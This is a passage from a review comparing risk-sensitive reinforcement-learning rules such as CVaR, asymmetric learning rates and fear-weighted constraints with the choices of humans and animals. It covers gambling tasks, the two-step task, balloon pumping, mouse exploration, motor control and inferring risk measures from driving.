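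This is better evidence for the mechanism than a good fit, because the researchers predicted the direction of the effect from work on rodents. But the study is small, and its patients, unlike the volunteers, have a serious illness. The fits were also less one-sided than in the earlier experiment, with unequal rates fitting better than the utility model for only 15 of the 26 participants, six of them patients.

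### A curve applied to surprises

With two learning rates, a surprise twice as large always moves the estimate twice as far. Shen, Tobia and colleagues (2013), in *Risk-sensitive Reinforcement Learning*, drop this assumption and pass each prediction error δ through a curve before learning from it:

$$V \leftarrow V + \alpha\, u(\delta), \qquad u(\delta) = \begin{cases} k_+\, \delta^{\,l_+} & \text{if } \delta \ge 0\\ -k_-\, (-\delta)^{\,l_-} & \text{if } \delta < 0\end{cases}$$

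With exponents of 1, the rule reduces to the two learning rates. Exponents below 1 give a curve that flattens in both directions, like the value curve in prospect theory. The learned value of a gamble with payoff $X$ is the $V$ at which the average of $u(X - V)$ is zero.

The curve also distorts probabilities, without any separate weighting function. Suppose a gamble has two outcomes, the better one has probability $p$, and both exponents equal $l$. The learned value is then a weighted average of the two outcomes, and solving for the weight $w$ on the better one gives

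$$\frac{w}{1-w} = \left(\frac{k_+}{k_-}\cdot\frac{p}{1-p}\right)^{1/l}.$$

An exponent above 1 pulls the odds towards even, so rare events get too much weight, and an exponent below 1 does the opposite. The table applies the formula to two of the curves that Shen and colleagues plot and to two learners with exponents of 1.

| Learner | Weight on a 1% chance of the better outcome | Weight on a 1% chance of the worse outcome |
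|---|---|---|
| Equal rates | 1% | 1% |
| Bad surprises count three times as much | 0.34% | 2.9% |
| Exponent 2, $k_+ = 0.5$, $k_- = 1$ | 6.6% | 12.4% |
| Exponent 0.5, $k_+ = 1$, $k_- = 1.5$ | 0.005% | 0.02% |

Shen and colleagues fitted their model to 30 young adults playing stockbrokers. Three times a round, participants invested between 0 and 3 euros, and the amount also determined which market they faced next. Investing 2 or 3 euros every time led to a path that earned 90 per round on average, while investing 0 or 1 led to one that lost 9.75. Seventeen participants mostly took the profitable path, six mostly took the losing one, and seven had no clear preference. The new model scored 500 points lower than ordinary Q-learning on a measure that rewards fit and penalises extra parameters, where lower is better. A model that applied the curve to the rewards instead of the surprises scored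 only 23 points lower than Q-learning.

However, caution is an odd explanation for staying on the losing path. The standard deviation was 14.9 on the profitable path and 6.9 on the losing one, so even a bad round on the profitable path would beat a good round on the other. Participants who stayed on the losing path may never have learned what the profitable one offered.

For most participants the fitted exponents were below 1 on both sides, which Shen and colleagues call consistent with prospect theory. The value curve does fit the theory, but exponents below 1 also make a learner neglect rare events, as the last row of the table shows, whereas prospect theory gives extra weight to both rare gains and rare losses. Shen and colleagues nevertheless match this pattern to the theory's weighting of losses.

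### Other explanations of the same choices

A person might also avoid gambles because surprise is unpleasant. *Surprise Acts as a Reducer of Outcome Value in Human Reinforcement Learning* (Sumiya and Katahira, 2020) proposes a model in which every outcome loses value in proportion to the surprise, so the person learns from $r - d\,|r - V|$ instead of $r$. With $d = 0.3$ and an expectation of 20, a win of 40 feels like 34 and a payment of 0 feels like −6. The model fitted two sets of choices better than unequal learning rates did: those of Niv's 16 participants, and those of 163 people who had chosen among four options with the same mean and different spreads.

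The two models are closer than this result implies. Subtracting $V$ from the reduced reward gives $\delta - d\,|\delta|$, which equals $(1-d)\,\delta$ for a good surprise and $(1+d)\,\delta$ for a bad one, so the model has two unequal learning rates, $\alpha(1-d)$ and $\alpha(1+d)$. The better fit must therefore come from other assumptions, such as the ranges and prior probabilities that Sumiya and Katahira gave the parameters, or the way each model treats the faster learning of the first few trials. Choices alone can't show that surprise is unpleasant, but other observations might, and Sumiya and Katahira cite some, including monkeys that hesitated before accepting food that was better than expected.

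*An association between prediction errors and risk-seeking*, by Moeller, Grohn and colleagues (2021), locates the effect at the moment of choice instead. They start from the fact that dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, seems both to signal prediction errors and to influence risk-taking. Their task had four pictures, whose rewards averaged 60 or 40 points and had a standard deviation of 20 or 5. When two good pictures appear, a participant does better than the overall average of 50, and this pleasant surprise should make the more variable picture more attractive. In the model, the attraction of picture $i$ is

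$$A_i = Q_i + \tanh(\omega\,\delta)\, S_i,$$

where $Q_i$ is its learned mean, $S_i$ its learned spread, δ the surprise when the pictures appear, and ω the strength of the effect. The function tanh keeps the multiplier between −1 and 1. With ω = 0.05 and learned spreads of about 16 and 4, the variable picture beats the steady one by 67.4 to 61.8 when both are good, and loses by 32.6 to 38.2 when both are bad. As predicted, participants took more risk after good surprises than after bad ones.

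Ludvig, Madan and colleagues (2014) found a similar shift in *Reward context determines risky choice in pigeons and humans*. Twenty-seven people chose between coloured doors. In one pair, the safe door gave 20 points and the risky one 0 or 40. In the other, the safe door gave 60 and the risky one 40 or 80. Six pigeons made equivalent choices for cups of food. By the end, both species chose the risky option about 35 percentage points more often in the high-value pair. A learner with two fixed rates should avoid both gambles equally, because the deduction is 20κ for both. The results also count against the coefficient of variation as a predictor of how far preferences depart from 50%, although it did well in Shafir's survey of animals. The coefficient is three times as large for the low-value gamble, but preferences there were no further from 50%.

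Ludvig and colleagues suggest that people and pigeons give extra weight to the best and worst outcomes they have experienced. The 0 makes the low-value gamble look bad, and the 80 makes the high-value one look good. Moeller's model predicts the same shift, because the high-value pair is also better than expected. Adding two doors, one that always takes away 20 points and one that always pays 100, could separate the explanations. The average would stay at 40, but 0 and 80 would no longer be the extremes, so the shift should shrink only if extreme outcomes cause it.

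In Lin and Dolan's *Decision-Making, Pro-variance Biases and Mood-Related Traits* (2024), participants chose between two decks of cards and saw a card from both each time, so they had no reason to pick the variable deck out of curiosity. Samples of 79 and 91 people again took more risk when both decks were good. Simulated learners with two learning rates did not show this difference. Moeller's model did, but it implies that people who gamble more than others on good decks should gamble less than others on bad ones. Lin and Dolan found that people who brood more tended to avoid variable decks of both kinds. The correlations were only −0.15 and −0.19 in the combined samples, so this is weak evidence against the model. A rule that learns the whole distribution of outcomes and uses CVaR to evaluate part of it best explained the differences between individuals.

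### Rare events and short memories

All these gambles had fairly common outcomes, whereas the engineered rules exist mainly to deal with rare disasters. The resemblance to people is less clear when outcomes are rare. Ralph Hertwig and three colleagues reported in 2004 that people who learn the odds from experience often choose as if they gave rare events too little weight, and later experiments have found the same. People who read a description of the same odds tend to choose as if they gave rare events too much weight, consistent with prospect theory.

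In a hypothetical choice, a risky button earns 1 with probability 0.99 and loses 50 with probability 0.01, while a safe button always earns 0.7. The risky button earns 0.49 on average, so even a risk-neutral chooser should avoid it. A planner that uses CVaR at α = 0.05 values it at −9.2 and strongly prefers the safe button. But if people try the risky button 50 times each, about 60% of them will never see the loss and will reasonably conclude that the button always earns 1. The other 40% will see the loss at least twice as often as its true rate. Most people therefore choose the risky button, although the evidence is accurate on average across people and nobody underweights anything they saw.

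Longer experience does not necessarily help, because a learner with a constant learning rate gradually forgets older results. Suppose the person sees the risky button's payoff on every round, whichever button they press, and learns at a rate of 0.3 from all surprises. A loss drops the estimate from 1 to −14.3, but after 12 good results it is above 0.7 again. This person prefers the risky button about 89% of the time.

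Stronger learning from bad surprises only partly corrects this. If the learning rate for good surprises is 0.1 instead, recovery takes 38 good results, and the person still prefers the risky button about 68% of the time. This happens even though the rare loss now has nearly three times its proper weight, which lowers the button's average learned value to −0.5, far below 0.7.

True underweighting would mean that a person has seen and remembered the loss at its real frequency but gives it too little weight when choosing. The flattening curve that Shen and colleagues fitted to their brokers would have this effect, since it shrinks large surprises. To detect underweighting, an experimenter would have to give everyone a representative sample, ask how often they think the loss occurs, and check whether they still neglect it when choosing. Ludvig's results suggest an opposing tendency to overweight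 a rare disaster, because it is usually also the worst outcome a person remembers. However, his gambles had even odds, so they do not show which effect is stronger.

If small samples explain most of the neglect, people might well share the engineers' concern for bad outcomes but lack the data, like a program trained without any failures. But if people underweight disasters they know about, their rule is the opposite of CVaR.

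### What dopamine recordings can establish

Dopamine neurons typically fire more when a reward is larger than predicted and less when it is smaller. In 2020 Will Dabney and colleagues proposed that predictions differ from neuron to neuron and together represent the whole distribution of possible rewards. The arithmetic is that of unequal learning rates, applied to each neuron separately. Let τ be a neuron's learning rate for better-than-predicted rewards divided by the sum of its two learning rates. Its prediction for an even chance of 0 or 40 then settles at 40τ, so neurons with τ = 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 would predict 4, 20 and 36. All three would predict 20 for a sure 20, so the population can distinguish the gamble from the sure reward even though both have the same mean.

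*Asymmetric and adaptive reward coding via normalized reinforcement learning* summarises Dabney's evidence that dopamine neurons differed in the reward size at which their response switched from negative to positive, and in how strongly they responded to good and bad surprises. These two differences were correlated across neurons, and the researchers could use them to reconstruct the distribution of rewards. The asymmetry in these recordings was in the firing of the dopamine neurons themselves, whereas the account of DYT1 dystonia places it in the downstream connections that learn from that firing. The paper adds that normalisation, a rescaling of the reward signal, could also produce the asymmetries if its settings differ between neurons.

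Later tests offer partial support. *Distributional reinforcement learning in prefrontal cortex* reports that neurons in the anterior cingulate cortex that were optimistic about one set of stimuli also tended to be optimistic about another (a correlation of 0.41), so the pattern was not merely a response to particular images. *Distinct temporal difference error signals in dopamine axons in three regions* finds that dopamine signals in one part of the striatum resembled those of pessimistic neurons, but leaves open whether a distributional code is responsible.

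Even if this code were confirmed, it would not show which rule a person follows. A brain that holds the whole distribution could average it (risk-neutral choice), use only the pessimistic neurons (a cautious rule similar to CVaR), or work out how much of it lies below a target (a limit on failure or a penalty for it). The brain may also track risk separately from value. In *The Anterior Insula Processes a Time-Resolved Subjective Risk Prediction Error*, Kim, Hellrung and colleagues (2025) scanned 41 people and found that activity in the insula, a fold of cortex at the side of the brain, reflected errors in predicting risk.

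Human brain scans are poor at distinguishing between learning models. Wilson and Niv (2015) showed in *Is Model Fitting Necessary for Model-Based fMRI?* that even large errors in a participant's estimated learning rate barely change which brain areas appear to follow the model. Shen and colleagues found that activity in the striatum, insula and cingulate cortex correlated with values from their risk-sensitive model, but found no such correlations for ordinary Q-learning. However, two models can fall on opposite sides of a statistical threshold without differing significantly from each other. Recordings can show that the brain carries a quantity some rule needs, but showing that the quantity drives choices requires changing it and seeing whether the choices change too. This is why the data from the 13 dystonia patients are more informative than the small sample suggests.

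## Planning under threat: people and mice in multi-step tasks

Most of the gambles in these experiments ended after one choice, but the machine rules were designed for longer problems, in which an early choice affects which later choices are available. Gagne and Dayan argued that psychologists had neglected such problems when studying risk, so they fitted CVaR to people's choices in one of the best-known two-step tasks.

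### CVaR in the two-step task

In the two-step task, a participant picks one of two pictures. One picture leads to a blue pair of squares 70% of the time and to a red pair 30% of the time, and the odds are reversed for the other picture. The participant then picks a square from the pair and either wins a reward or gets nothing. Each of the four squares has its own chance of giving a reward, which drifts over the 200 trials, so participants have to keep learning. Gagne and Dayan took their data from an earlier study of more than 2,000 people and used the 792 who had responded on every trial, a group that may be more careful than most.

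For each square, the model keeps an estimated chance of winning and a variance that measures how unsure the person is of that estimate. Choosing a square moves its estimate towards the result and reduces its variance. While the person doesn't choose a square, its estimate drifts back towards 0.5 and its variance grows. The person values each square by the CVaR of this distribution, which at α = 0.1 is the estimate minus about 1.755 standard deviations. The value of a picture depends partly on planning with the 70/30 odds and partly on how well the picture has turned out before. The model also includes a tendency to repeat the last choice of picture.

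Gagne and Dayan compared this model with a risk-neutral version, in which α is 1. They used BIC, a score that is lower for a better fit and penalises extra parameters. The average BIC was 368.8 with CVaR and 371.5 without it, while random guessing on all 400 choices would give about 555. However, the CVaR model had the lower BIC for only 40.2% of participants. Its average can still be lower because it contains the risk-neutral model as a special case, so its BIC is never higher by more than the penalty for its two extra parameters, about 12 points. For the participants whose BIC was lower with CVaR, the average difference must have been between about 7 and 25 points. Many of them had an α below 0.2. The data therefore suggest strong caution in a large minority of people, with little sign of it in the rest.

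Gagne and Dayan tested the reliability of their α estimates by simulating choices from the fitted model and estimating α again from those choices. The original and recovered values had a rank correlation of 0.71. The estimates are good enough for comparing groups but rough for judging one person, because this correlation accounts for only about half of the variation in the ranks.

### Caution that looks like habit

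Suppose a participant has often chosen one square and now estimates its chance of winning at 45%, with a standard deviation of 0.1. They have neglected another square and estimate its chance at 50%, with a standard deviation of 0.2. At α = 0.1, the familiar square is worth 0.45 − 0.18 = 0.27 and the neglected one is worth 0.50 − 0.35 = 0.15, so the participant stays with the familiar square. A risk-neutral model can explain this choice only as a habit of repeating choices, or as learning so slow that the participant has not yet noticed the familiar square getting worse.

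Gagne and Dayan demonstrated the effect in a simulation in which one option paid well at first and then stopped paying. The risk-neutral chooser switched to the other option on trial 10, and the chooser with α = 0.1 on trial 13. When they fitted a risk-neutral model to simulated cautious choices, they estimated learning rates that were too low and a habit that the simulated choosers did not have. In the real data, allowing for caution raised the estimated learning rates of the cautious participants and weakened their estimated habits, though some habit remained.

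The opposite mistake, taking habit for caution, may also be possible. Model recovery checks whether data simulated from one decision rule are attributed to that rule when several are fitted. A full check here would also simulate risk-neutral people with strong habits and count how often the CVaR model is selected.

The model also mixes a dislike of risk with a dislike of ambiguity, or unknown odds. If a participant knew for certain that a square won half the time, their estimate of its odds would have no variance, so the square would be worth 0.5 at every α, even though its result is as unpredictable as a coin toss. Known risk enters the model only through the 70/30 odds of reaching each pair. Applying CVaR to the wins and losses would not have worked, because at α = 0.1 every square with a 90% or lower chance of winning would be worth 0. Gagne and Dayan acknowledge that their measure covers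 both attitudes, and call it risk sensitivity to match the usage in finance and machine learning.

The worst result of a trial in the two-step task is no reward, and no state counts as failure, so these fits cannot show whether people limit their chance of failing or weigh it against reward. They also cannot show which form of CVaR people use, since the fixed, precommitted and nested forms gave equivalent results for the 792 participants. Gagne and Dayan add that the same people might not be cautious in other tasks.

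### Pumping up a balloon

The Balloon Analogue Risk Task has something closer to an error state. Participants pump up a balloon on a screen and earn a little money with each pump. They can stop at any time and keep the money, but if the balloon bursts, they lose everything they earned on it. Researchers have widely used the task to measure risk-taking in patients and healthy people.

Sui, Dayan and Lloyd (2024), in *Exploring Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)*, worked out which choices are optimal under CVaR when every pump has the same chance of bursting the balloon. They chose this simplification because Thomas Wallsten and colleagues had found that a model with a constant chance best fit people's choices, even when the chance increases with each pump.

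Suppose each pump earns 1 coin and bursts the balloon with probability 0.1. A plan of $n$ pumps pays $n$ coins with probability $0.9^n$ and otherwise nothing, so a risk-neutral person should plan nine or ten pumps. At α = 0.5, a precommitted chooser scores a plan by the average of its worst half of outcomes:

$$\operatorname{CVaR}_{0.5} = n \times \frac{0.9^n - 0.5}{0.5} \quad \text{when } 0.9^n \ge 0.5.$$

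This value is highest at three pumps, where it equals 1.37. A nested chooser with the same α treats the chance of bursting as 0.2 at every pump. With three coins in hand, a fourth pump is worth 0.8 × 4 = 3.2, so this chooser continues. With four coins, a fifth pump is worth 0.8 × 5 = 4, so stopping and continuing are equally good.

Precommitted CVaR is therefore more cautious than nested CVaR here, whereas the opposite was true in Gagne and Dayan's examples. Sui and colleagues explain the reversal by the kind of luck each task allows. Good luck makes a precommitted chooser more cautious, and anyone still pumping has had only good luck, because a burst ends the round. In the example, α falls from 0.5 to 0.44 after one pump, 0.38 after two and 0.31 after three, and at 0.31 a fourth pump is no longer worthwhile.

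With a single balloon, a nested chooser with α = 0.5 who knows the chance of bursting is 10% behaves exactly like a risk-neutral person who believes it is 20%. Over many balloons, the risk-neutral person should learn that bursts are rarer than they believed and start to pump more. The nested chooser already knows the true chance, so they have no such reason to pump more.

Sui and colleagues also simulated learners who faced five identical balloons without knowing how easily they burst. How much these learners explored depended on both their caution and their initial beliefs. Sui and colleagues describe the wider project in *Optimal Risk-Sensitive Behavior in the Balloon Analogue Risk Task (BART)*, where they report that more cautious learners were slower to approach their own best policy. Both accounts leave fitting these models to human data as a next step, so the work so far offers predictions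 about people but no evidence that people use CVaR.

### Mice and an unfamiliar object

Researchers have fitted a model of this kind to animal behavior. Korleki Akiti and colleagues put an unfamiliar object near one corner of an arena that their mice already knew, and recorded how the mice approached it. At first every mouse approached cautiously, keeping its tail behind its body. Some later came close with their tails exposed, while others took much longer to do so or never did.

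Shen and Dayan (2025), in *Individual differences in tail risk sensitive exploration using Bayes-adaptive Markov decision processes*, sorted the 26 mice into three groups. The 12 brave mice switched to confident approaches, visited the object often and then lost interest. Five intermediate mice also switched but kept visiting at a steady rate. The nine timid mice never made a confident approach.

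In the model, a mouse chooses between staying in a safe place and visiting the object for two, three or four steps. Curiosity draws it out. The urge to explore runs down during a visit and builds up again while the mouse is away. The mouse also allows for a predator that might notice it, although no predator was ever there. If $\theta_\tau$ is the chance of being noticed at step τ after escaping notice until then, the chance of being noticed by step τ is

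$$h_\tau = h_{\tau-1} + (1 - h_{\tau-1})\,\theta_\tau.$$

With $\theta_1 = 0$, $\theta_2 = 0.2$ and $\theta_3 = 0.3$, the chance that a predator notices the mouse is 0.2 for a two-step visit and 0.44 for a three-step visit. A cautious approach satisfies less curiosity but gives the mouse a better chance of escaping if a predator notices it. The mouse weighs these risks and benefits using nested CVaR and updates its beliefs after each visit.

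Since no predator appears, every safe visit lowers a mouse's estimate of the danger, but by less if the mouse held its first belief more firmly. Suppose two mice both start with a 28% estimate of being noticed at the second step. The first mouse's belief carries as much weight as two earlier visits, so ten safe visits reduce its estimate to about 5%. The second mouse's belief carries as much weight as 50 visits, so ten safe visits reduce its estimate only to about 23%. The second mouse may lose its curiosity before it has learned that the object is harmless. Shen and Dayan call this self-censoring, and their model uses it to explain lasting fear in a place where nothing bad happens.

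Shen and Dayan could not separate caution from pessimistic beliefs, although timid mice generally had lower fitted values of α, as CVaR would suggest. For every mouse, a lower α with a more optimistic starting belief fitted about as well as a higher α with a more pessimistic one. A risk-neutral model in which only the beliefs varied fitted the full range of behaviour equally well. When they gave all the mice the same beliefs and varied only α, the model failed, because α cannot explain why one mouse is comfortable with visits of three steps but not four. The comparison was uneven, since beliefs had six adjustable parameters and caution had one. Still, these data do not justify adding CVaR to a model that already includes beliefs.

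Nine other mice encountered a familiar object in a new setting, and the brave ones had a higher fitted α on average than the brave mice in the main experiment. This adds to the doubt that α measures a lasting trait, since familiarity with the object should not change such a trait. Shen and Dayan call the difference surprising, but cannot tell whether the mice differed in caution or whether the fitted α reflected a difference in beliefs.

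Akiti and colleagues also destroyed dopamine neurons that project to the tail of the striatum. The mice became braver and switched to confident approaches sooner. This shows that the neurons contribute to timidity, but losing them could have made the mice more optimistic about the object or made predators seem less harmful.

Caution and pessimism should become distinguishable with enough experience, because safe visits eventually correct a pessimistic animal's false belief but do not remove a cautious animal's dislike of bad outcomes. The timid mice had little such experience because they kept their visits short.

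### Expecting avoidance to fail

A person can also be pessimistic about their own future actions. *Anxiety, avoidance, and sequential evaluation* (Zorowitz, Momennejad and Daw, 2020) uses this pessimism to explain several symptoms of anxiety disorders. In a summary of the work, Zorowitz explains that a danger people can avoid later should not threaten them now. But someone who wrongly expects to fail to avoid it has reason to fear it much earlier.

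The model uses a learning rule that Chris Gaskett proposed in 2003. Where ordinary Q-learning values a state by its best action, this rule mixes the best action with the worst:

$$V(s) = (1 - w)\max_a Q(s,a) + w \min_a Q(s,a),$$

where $w$, between 0 and 1, is the weight of pessimism. Imagine a corridor that ends at a ledge. Stepping off the ledge costs 10, and a person can turn back from any square at no cost. At $w = 0$ every square is worth 0, because the person will simply turn back. At $w = 0.5$ the square next to the ledge is worth −5, the one before it −2.5, and each square further back half as much again. If somebody offered this person 2 to stand on one of the squares, they would refuse at the two squares nearest the ledge. At $w = 0.8$ they would refuse at the nearest seven.

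One false belief can therefore produce an exaggerated sense of threat, fear of places far from the danger, and persistent avoidance. Zorowitz and colleagues note that the first two occur across many anxiety disorders. The avoidance also preserves the belief, since a person who stays out of the corridor never learns that turning back is easy.

Nested CVaR can also produce fear many steps before a danger, but only by exaggerating the probability of bad luck, and the corridor involves no luck. A chooser who uses CVaR and trusts themselves to turn back would therefore value every square at 0, whatever their α. Mahajan and Seymour say researchers still need a task that can distinguish the two accounts.

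The pessimistic account fits symptoms that clinicians already knew about, which is weaker support than a successful prediction would be. Studies of learning also suggest a simpler explanation, that anxious people give rewards less weight relative to punishments. *Approach-avoidance reinforcement learning as a translational and computational model of anxiety-related avoidance* reports this pattern in people who felt more anxious during a task. The link was repeatable but very weak, with a rank correlation of −0.099 in the first sample and −0.096 in the second. Most of the variation in anxiety therefore remains unexplained, and pessimism about control could account for some of it.

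### Fear as a soft constraint

CVaR and pessimistic learning both combine harms and rewards into a single value, whereas a constrained decision process keeps them separate. Mahajan and Seymour think people probably treat some harms, such as severe injury, in this separate way. However, they describe constrained decision processes as primarily an engineering framework and, for biology, a useful "conceptual lens". They suggest that the brain may approximate a solution to a constrained problem, rather than solve it, by letting a separate fear system influence a system that seeks rewards.

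They base this on a model from Mahajan, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Balancing safety and efficiency in human decision-making*. The reward-seeking system learns the value $Q$ of each action from rewards and punishments together. The fear system learns only how much pain to expect in each situation, $V_p$, and pushes towards withdrawal. Later rewards cannot erase what it has learned, because it never records them. If $f$ is the weight on fear, the tendencies to approach and to withdraw are

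$$\text{approach: } (1-f)\,Q_{\text{approach}}, \qquad \text{withdraw: } (1-f)\,Q_{\text{withdraw}} + f\,V_p.$$

The person is more likely to approach than withdraw only if

$$Q_{\text{approach}} - Q_{\text{withdraw}} > \frac{f}{1-f}\,V_p.$$

For any given $f$ below 1, the constraint is soft, because it penalizes expected pain but a large enough reward always outweighs the penalty. The extra penalty per unit of pain is 1 at $f = 0.5$ and 9 at $f = 0.9$.

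The weight can also change with experience. Mahajan and colleagues let $f$ rise with the average size of recent prediction errors, so fear has most influence when outcomes are hard to predict. This resembles the adaptive penalty weights that Szepesvári discusses, but those rise when a policy breaks its limit, while $f$ rises with surprise whether or not the pain has exceeded any limit. If severe pain became perfectly predictable, $f$ would fall to zero and pain would affect choices only through $Q$. The model therefore explains caution in unfamiliar situations better than it explains a fixed refusal to accept certain harms.

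In simulations, a learner crossed a grid with painful squares to reach a goal. Raising a fixed fear weight to 0.5 reduced total pain but made the learner slower to reach the goal, and a weight of 0.9 made both worse. With the adaptive weight, the learner was almost as safe as with 0.5 and reached the goal much faster. Mahajan and colleagues tuned the adaptive rule separately for each grid, so they claim only that some settings work well.

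They then tested 28 people in virtual reality. Over 240 trials, participants met jellyfish of four colours and had to either touch each one or pull their hand back. The correct response avoided a painful electric shock 80% of the time, and the wrong one 20% of the time. For two of the colours, however, participants had a 50% chance of a shock during the first half of the trials, whatever they did. They received 89 shocks on average, compared with the 120 expected from random responses.

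A model with an adaptive fear weight fitted the choices and reaction times better than one with a fixed weight. But direct measures of the predicted bias in choices and reaction times showed no significant effect, so the evidence comes from the model comparison. Outcomes also became more predictable during the experiment, so the comparison could favour the adaptive weight even if fear faded for some other reason, such as practice. Mahajan and colleagues recommend a version of the experiment in which some outcomes become less predictable instead. Participants could gain only relief from shocks, so the experiment did not test whether people refuse to exceed some level of pain even for a large reward.

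In *Modeling Avoidance in Mood and Anxiety Disorders Using Reinforcement Learning*, Mkrtchian, Aylward and colleagues (2017) gave 101 people a task in which they had to act or hold back under the threat of unpredictable shocks. Participants with mood and anxiety disorders relied more than healthy ones on an automatic bias towards holding back. This supports the idea that such a bias affects avoidance, but it is not a limit on harm. Mahajan and colleagues do not claim that a separate fear system is necessary, because a single system with greater sensitivity to punishment might behave similarly.

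## Movement and driving: comparing people with controllers on control tasks

The experiments so far mostly let people choose from a short list of options. A controller usually has to correct a moving system many times a second as noise pushes it off course. People do the same when they catch a ball or follow a car, so researchers can give a person and a controller the same problem and compare their corrections.

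### Steering a ball through noise

Nagengast, Braun and Wolpert (2010), in *Risk-Sensitive Optimal Feedback Control Accounts for Sensorimotor Behavior under Uncertainty*, had people steer a virtual ball towards a target line 15 centimetres away. The ball always reached the line after one second, but random forces pushed it sideways, and participants moved a handle left or right to push back. They received penalty points in proportion to the square of each push and the square of the ball's final distance from the centre of the line. They had to keep their average total penalty as low as possible.

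David Jacobson worked out the exponential-utility controller for this kind of system. As the noise grows, a risk-averse controller corrects more strongly, a risk-seeking one corrects more gently, and a risk-neutral one does not change its corrections. An experimenter can distinguish these three kinds of behavior by measuring how strongly the same person corrects the same deviation at two noise levels.

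Six people each completed 1,400 trials, at two noise levels and with two penalties for pushing. Without any steering, the ball would have missed the centre by five times as much at high noise as at low noise. Nagengast and colleagues used the ball's position and velocity late in each trial to predict the push 0.15 seconds later, a delay that allows for human reaction time. A person's correction strength is how steeply their push rises with the ball's distance from the centre.

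When the penalty for pushing was low, five of the six people corrected significantly more strongly at the high noise level, and four did when the penalty was high. Nobody's response to velocity changed significantly, but the exponential-utility controller predicts only a small change. For most people, pushing also made up a larger share of the total penalty when there was more noise, whereas a risk-neutral controller would keep this share constant. The penalty for a push is certain and the final error is not, so these people were accepting a certain penalty to reduce their uncertainty, much as they would by buying insurance.

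Nagengast and colleagues also estimated each person's risk parameter separately at each of the two penalties for pushing, and the estimates were consistent for five of the six people. This agreement is better evidence for a stable risk attitude than a good fit would be, because the procedure did not force the estimates to match. The evidence covers only this task, though, and the researchers warn that the same people might show a different attitude in another one.

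They also tested some simpler explanations. Adding realistic sensory noise and a reaction delay to a risk-neutral controller barely changed its corrections. It is harder to rule out that people adapted incompletely to the handle, because its force per centimetre differed between noise levels. Early trials showed no sign of this when pushing was heavily penalised, but the comparison had only three people in each group. When pushing was lightly penalised, the comparison was impossible because all six people had met the two settings in the same order.

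A harder problem is that the analysis takes the points at face value. Suppose someone minds large misses more than the quadratic penalty implies. In the one-step problem used earlier to illustrate Jacobson's controller, let the private cost of a final error $y$ be $y^2/2 + ky^4/4$ instead of $y^2/2$. For small deviations $x$, the push with the lowest average cost is then

$$u = -\frac{1 + 3k\sigma^2}{2 + 3k\sigma^2}\,x,$$

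which grows with the noise variance σ² although this person is risk-neutral. At $k\sigma^2 = 1/3$ it corrects two-thirds of the deviation, exactly as the exponential-utility controller does at βσ² = 0.5. If the variance then rose by half, this person would correct 71% and the exponential-utility controller 80%, so a third noise level could separate them. Nagengast and colleagues considered a private cost that levels off for large errors, and rightly ruled it out because it has the opposite effect. Their results therefore count strongly against a risk-neutral controller with quadratic costs, but are weaker evidence for the exponential-utility rule.

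The stronger corrections could also come from a controller designed to allow for errors in its model of the ball. Nagengast and colleagues accept this interpretation, which follows from the equivalence between exponential utility and planning against an adversary.

### Gambling with one's own aim

Wu, Delgado and Maloney (2009), in *Economic decision-making compared with an equivalent motor task*, turned ordinary lotteries into movement tasks. In a motor lottery, the chance of each outcome comes from the person's own inaccuracy (Wu, Delgado and Maloney, 2011, *The Neural Correlates of Subjective Utility of Monetary Outcome and Probability Weight*). Someone whose pointing errors have a standard deviation of 4 millimetres will hit a strip 5.4 millimetres wide half the time and a strip 13.2 millimetres wide 90% of the time. An experimenter can therefore offer that person a 50% chance of $100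 or a 90% chance of $50 by assigning $100 to the narrower strip and $50 to the wider one.

The same people were more risk-seeking with motor lotteries than with the equivalent money lotteries. In a second experiment, Wu and colleagues used 120 pairs of lotteries, with prizes from $30 to $150 and probabilities from 0.2 to 0.96, to estimate each person's value curve and probability weighting separately. The value curves did not differ consistently between the two forms, but the weighting did. With money lotteries, people gave too much weight to small probabilities and too little to large ones, as in prospect theory, while with motor lotteries they did the opposite.

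Learning odds from experience can also reverse the weighting, and people learn how often they hit a target by trying, so movement itself may not be the cause. Either way, a weighting function estimated from printed gambles can't be assumed to describe the same person at the wheel.

These results are consistent with the caution of the people who steered the ball, because someone can be more risk-seeking with movements than with money and still be cautious overall. The uncertainty in the ball task also came from a computer pushing the ball, whereas in a motor lottery it comes from the person's own inaccuracy, which they may underestimate.

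In a 2013 experiment, Megan O'Brien and Alaa Ahmed found risk-seeking in a task that resembles a control problem with an error state. People moved a cursor as close as they could to the edge of a virtual cliff, by reaching with an arm or leaning with the whole body. They earned more points for stopping nearer the edge and lost points for going over. O'Brien and Ahmed compared each person's stopping points with those of a risk-neutral planner with the same variability. People stopped closer to the edge than the planner, especially when leaning.

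The same aim can have several explanations. Suppose a player scores 100 at the edge, loses 10 for each centimetre short of it, and loses 500 for going over. If the player's stopping points have a standard deviation of 1 centimetre, a risk-neutral planner would aim about 2.5 centimetres short and go over 0.6% of the time. If the player instead aims only 1.7 centimetres short and goes over 4.5% of the time, they may enjoy risk. But a risk-neutral player would choose the same aim if they believed their standard deviation was 0.63 centimetres, or if they knew their true accuracy but treated going over as scoring nothing instead of losing 500.

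A cliff can also change how much people learn from their errors. In *Learning from the value of your mistakes*, participants adapted to a force that disturbed their reaching movements, with a cliff-like region on one side. They adapted less to errors away from the cliff than to errors of the same size when there was no cliff, so they kept drifting towards the safe side. This resembles the unequal learning rates in Mihatsch and Neuneier's method, but a cautious learner in that method would be expected to learn more from dangerous errors, and the participants did not.

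### Inferring a risk measure from driving

In the ball task, the experimenters set the cost function and the noise. Researchers studying a driver don't know what the driver wants or how the driver judges danger, so they have to infer both from the driving. Inverse reinforcement learning usually assumes that a person minimises expected cost, then looks for the cost function that best explains their actions. In *Risk-sensitive Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Coherent Risk Models* (2017), Majumdar, Singh and colleagues infer a risk measure as well as the cost function.

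Any coherent risk measure, such as CVaR, equals the expected cost under the worst probability distribution in some set. Majumdar and colleagues use this fact to infer the set from the driver's actions, instead of choosing a particular risk measure in advance.

Here is a simplified case. A driver chooses a gap of $g$ metres behind another car. If the leading car carries on, the driver's cost is $g^2$ for lagging behind. If it brakes, the cost is $(10-g)^2$ for being too close. A driver who gives braking a probability of $q$ minimises

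$$(1-q)\,g^2 + q\,(10-g)^2,$$

and the best gap is $g = 10q$. If the leader really brakes 10% of the time, a risk-neutral driver leaves 1 metre. Suppose an observer sees a driver leave 4 metres. At that gap braking costs 36 and carrying on costs 16, so the adversary must be using the highest braking probability it is allowed, and that probability is 0.4. The observer now knows the upper end of the set. Finding the lower end would take a situation in which braking is the better outcome for the driver.

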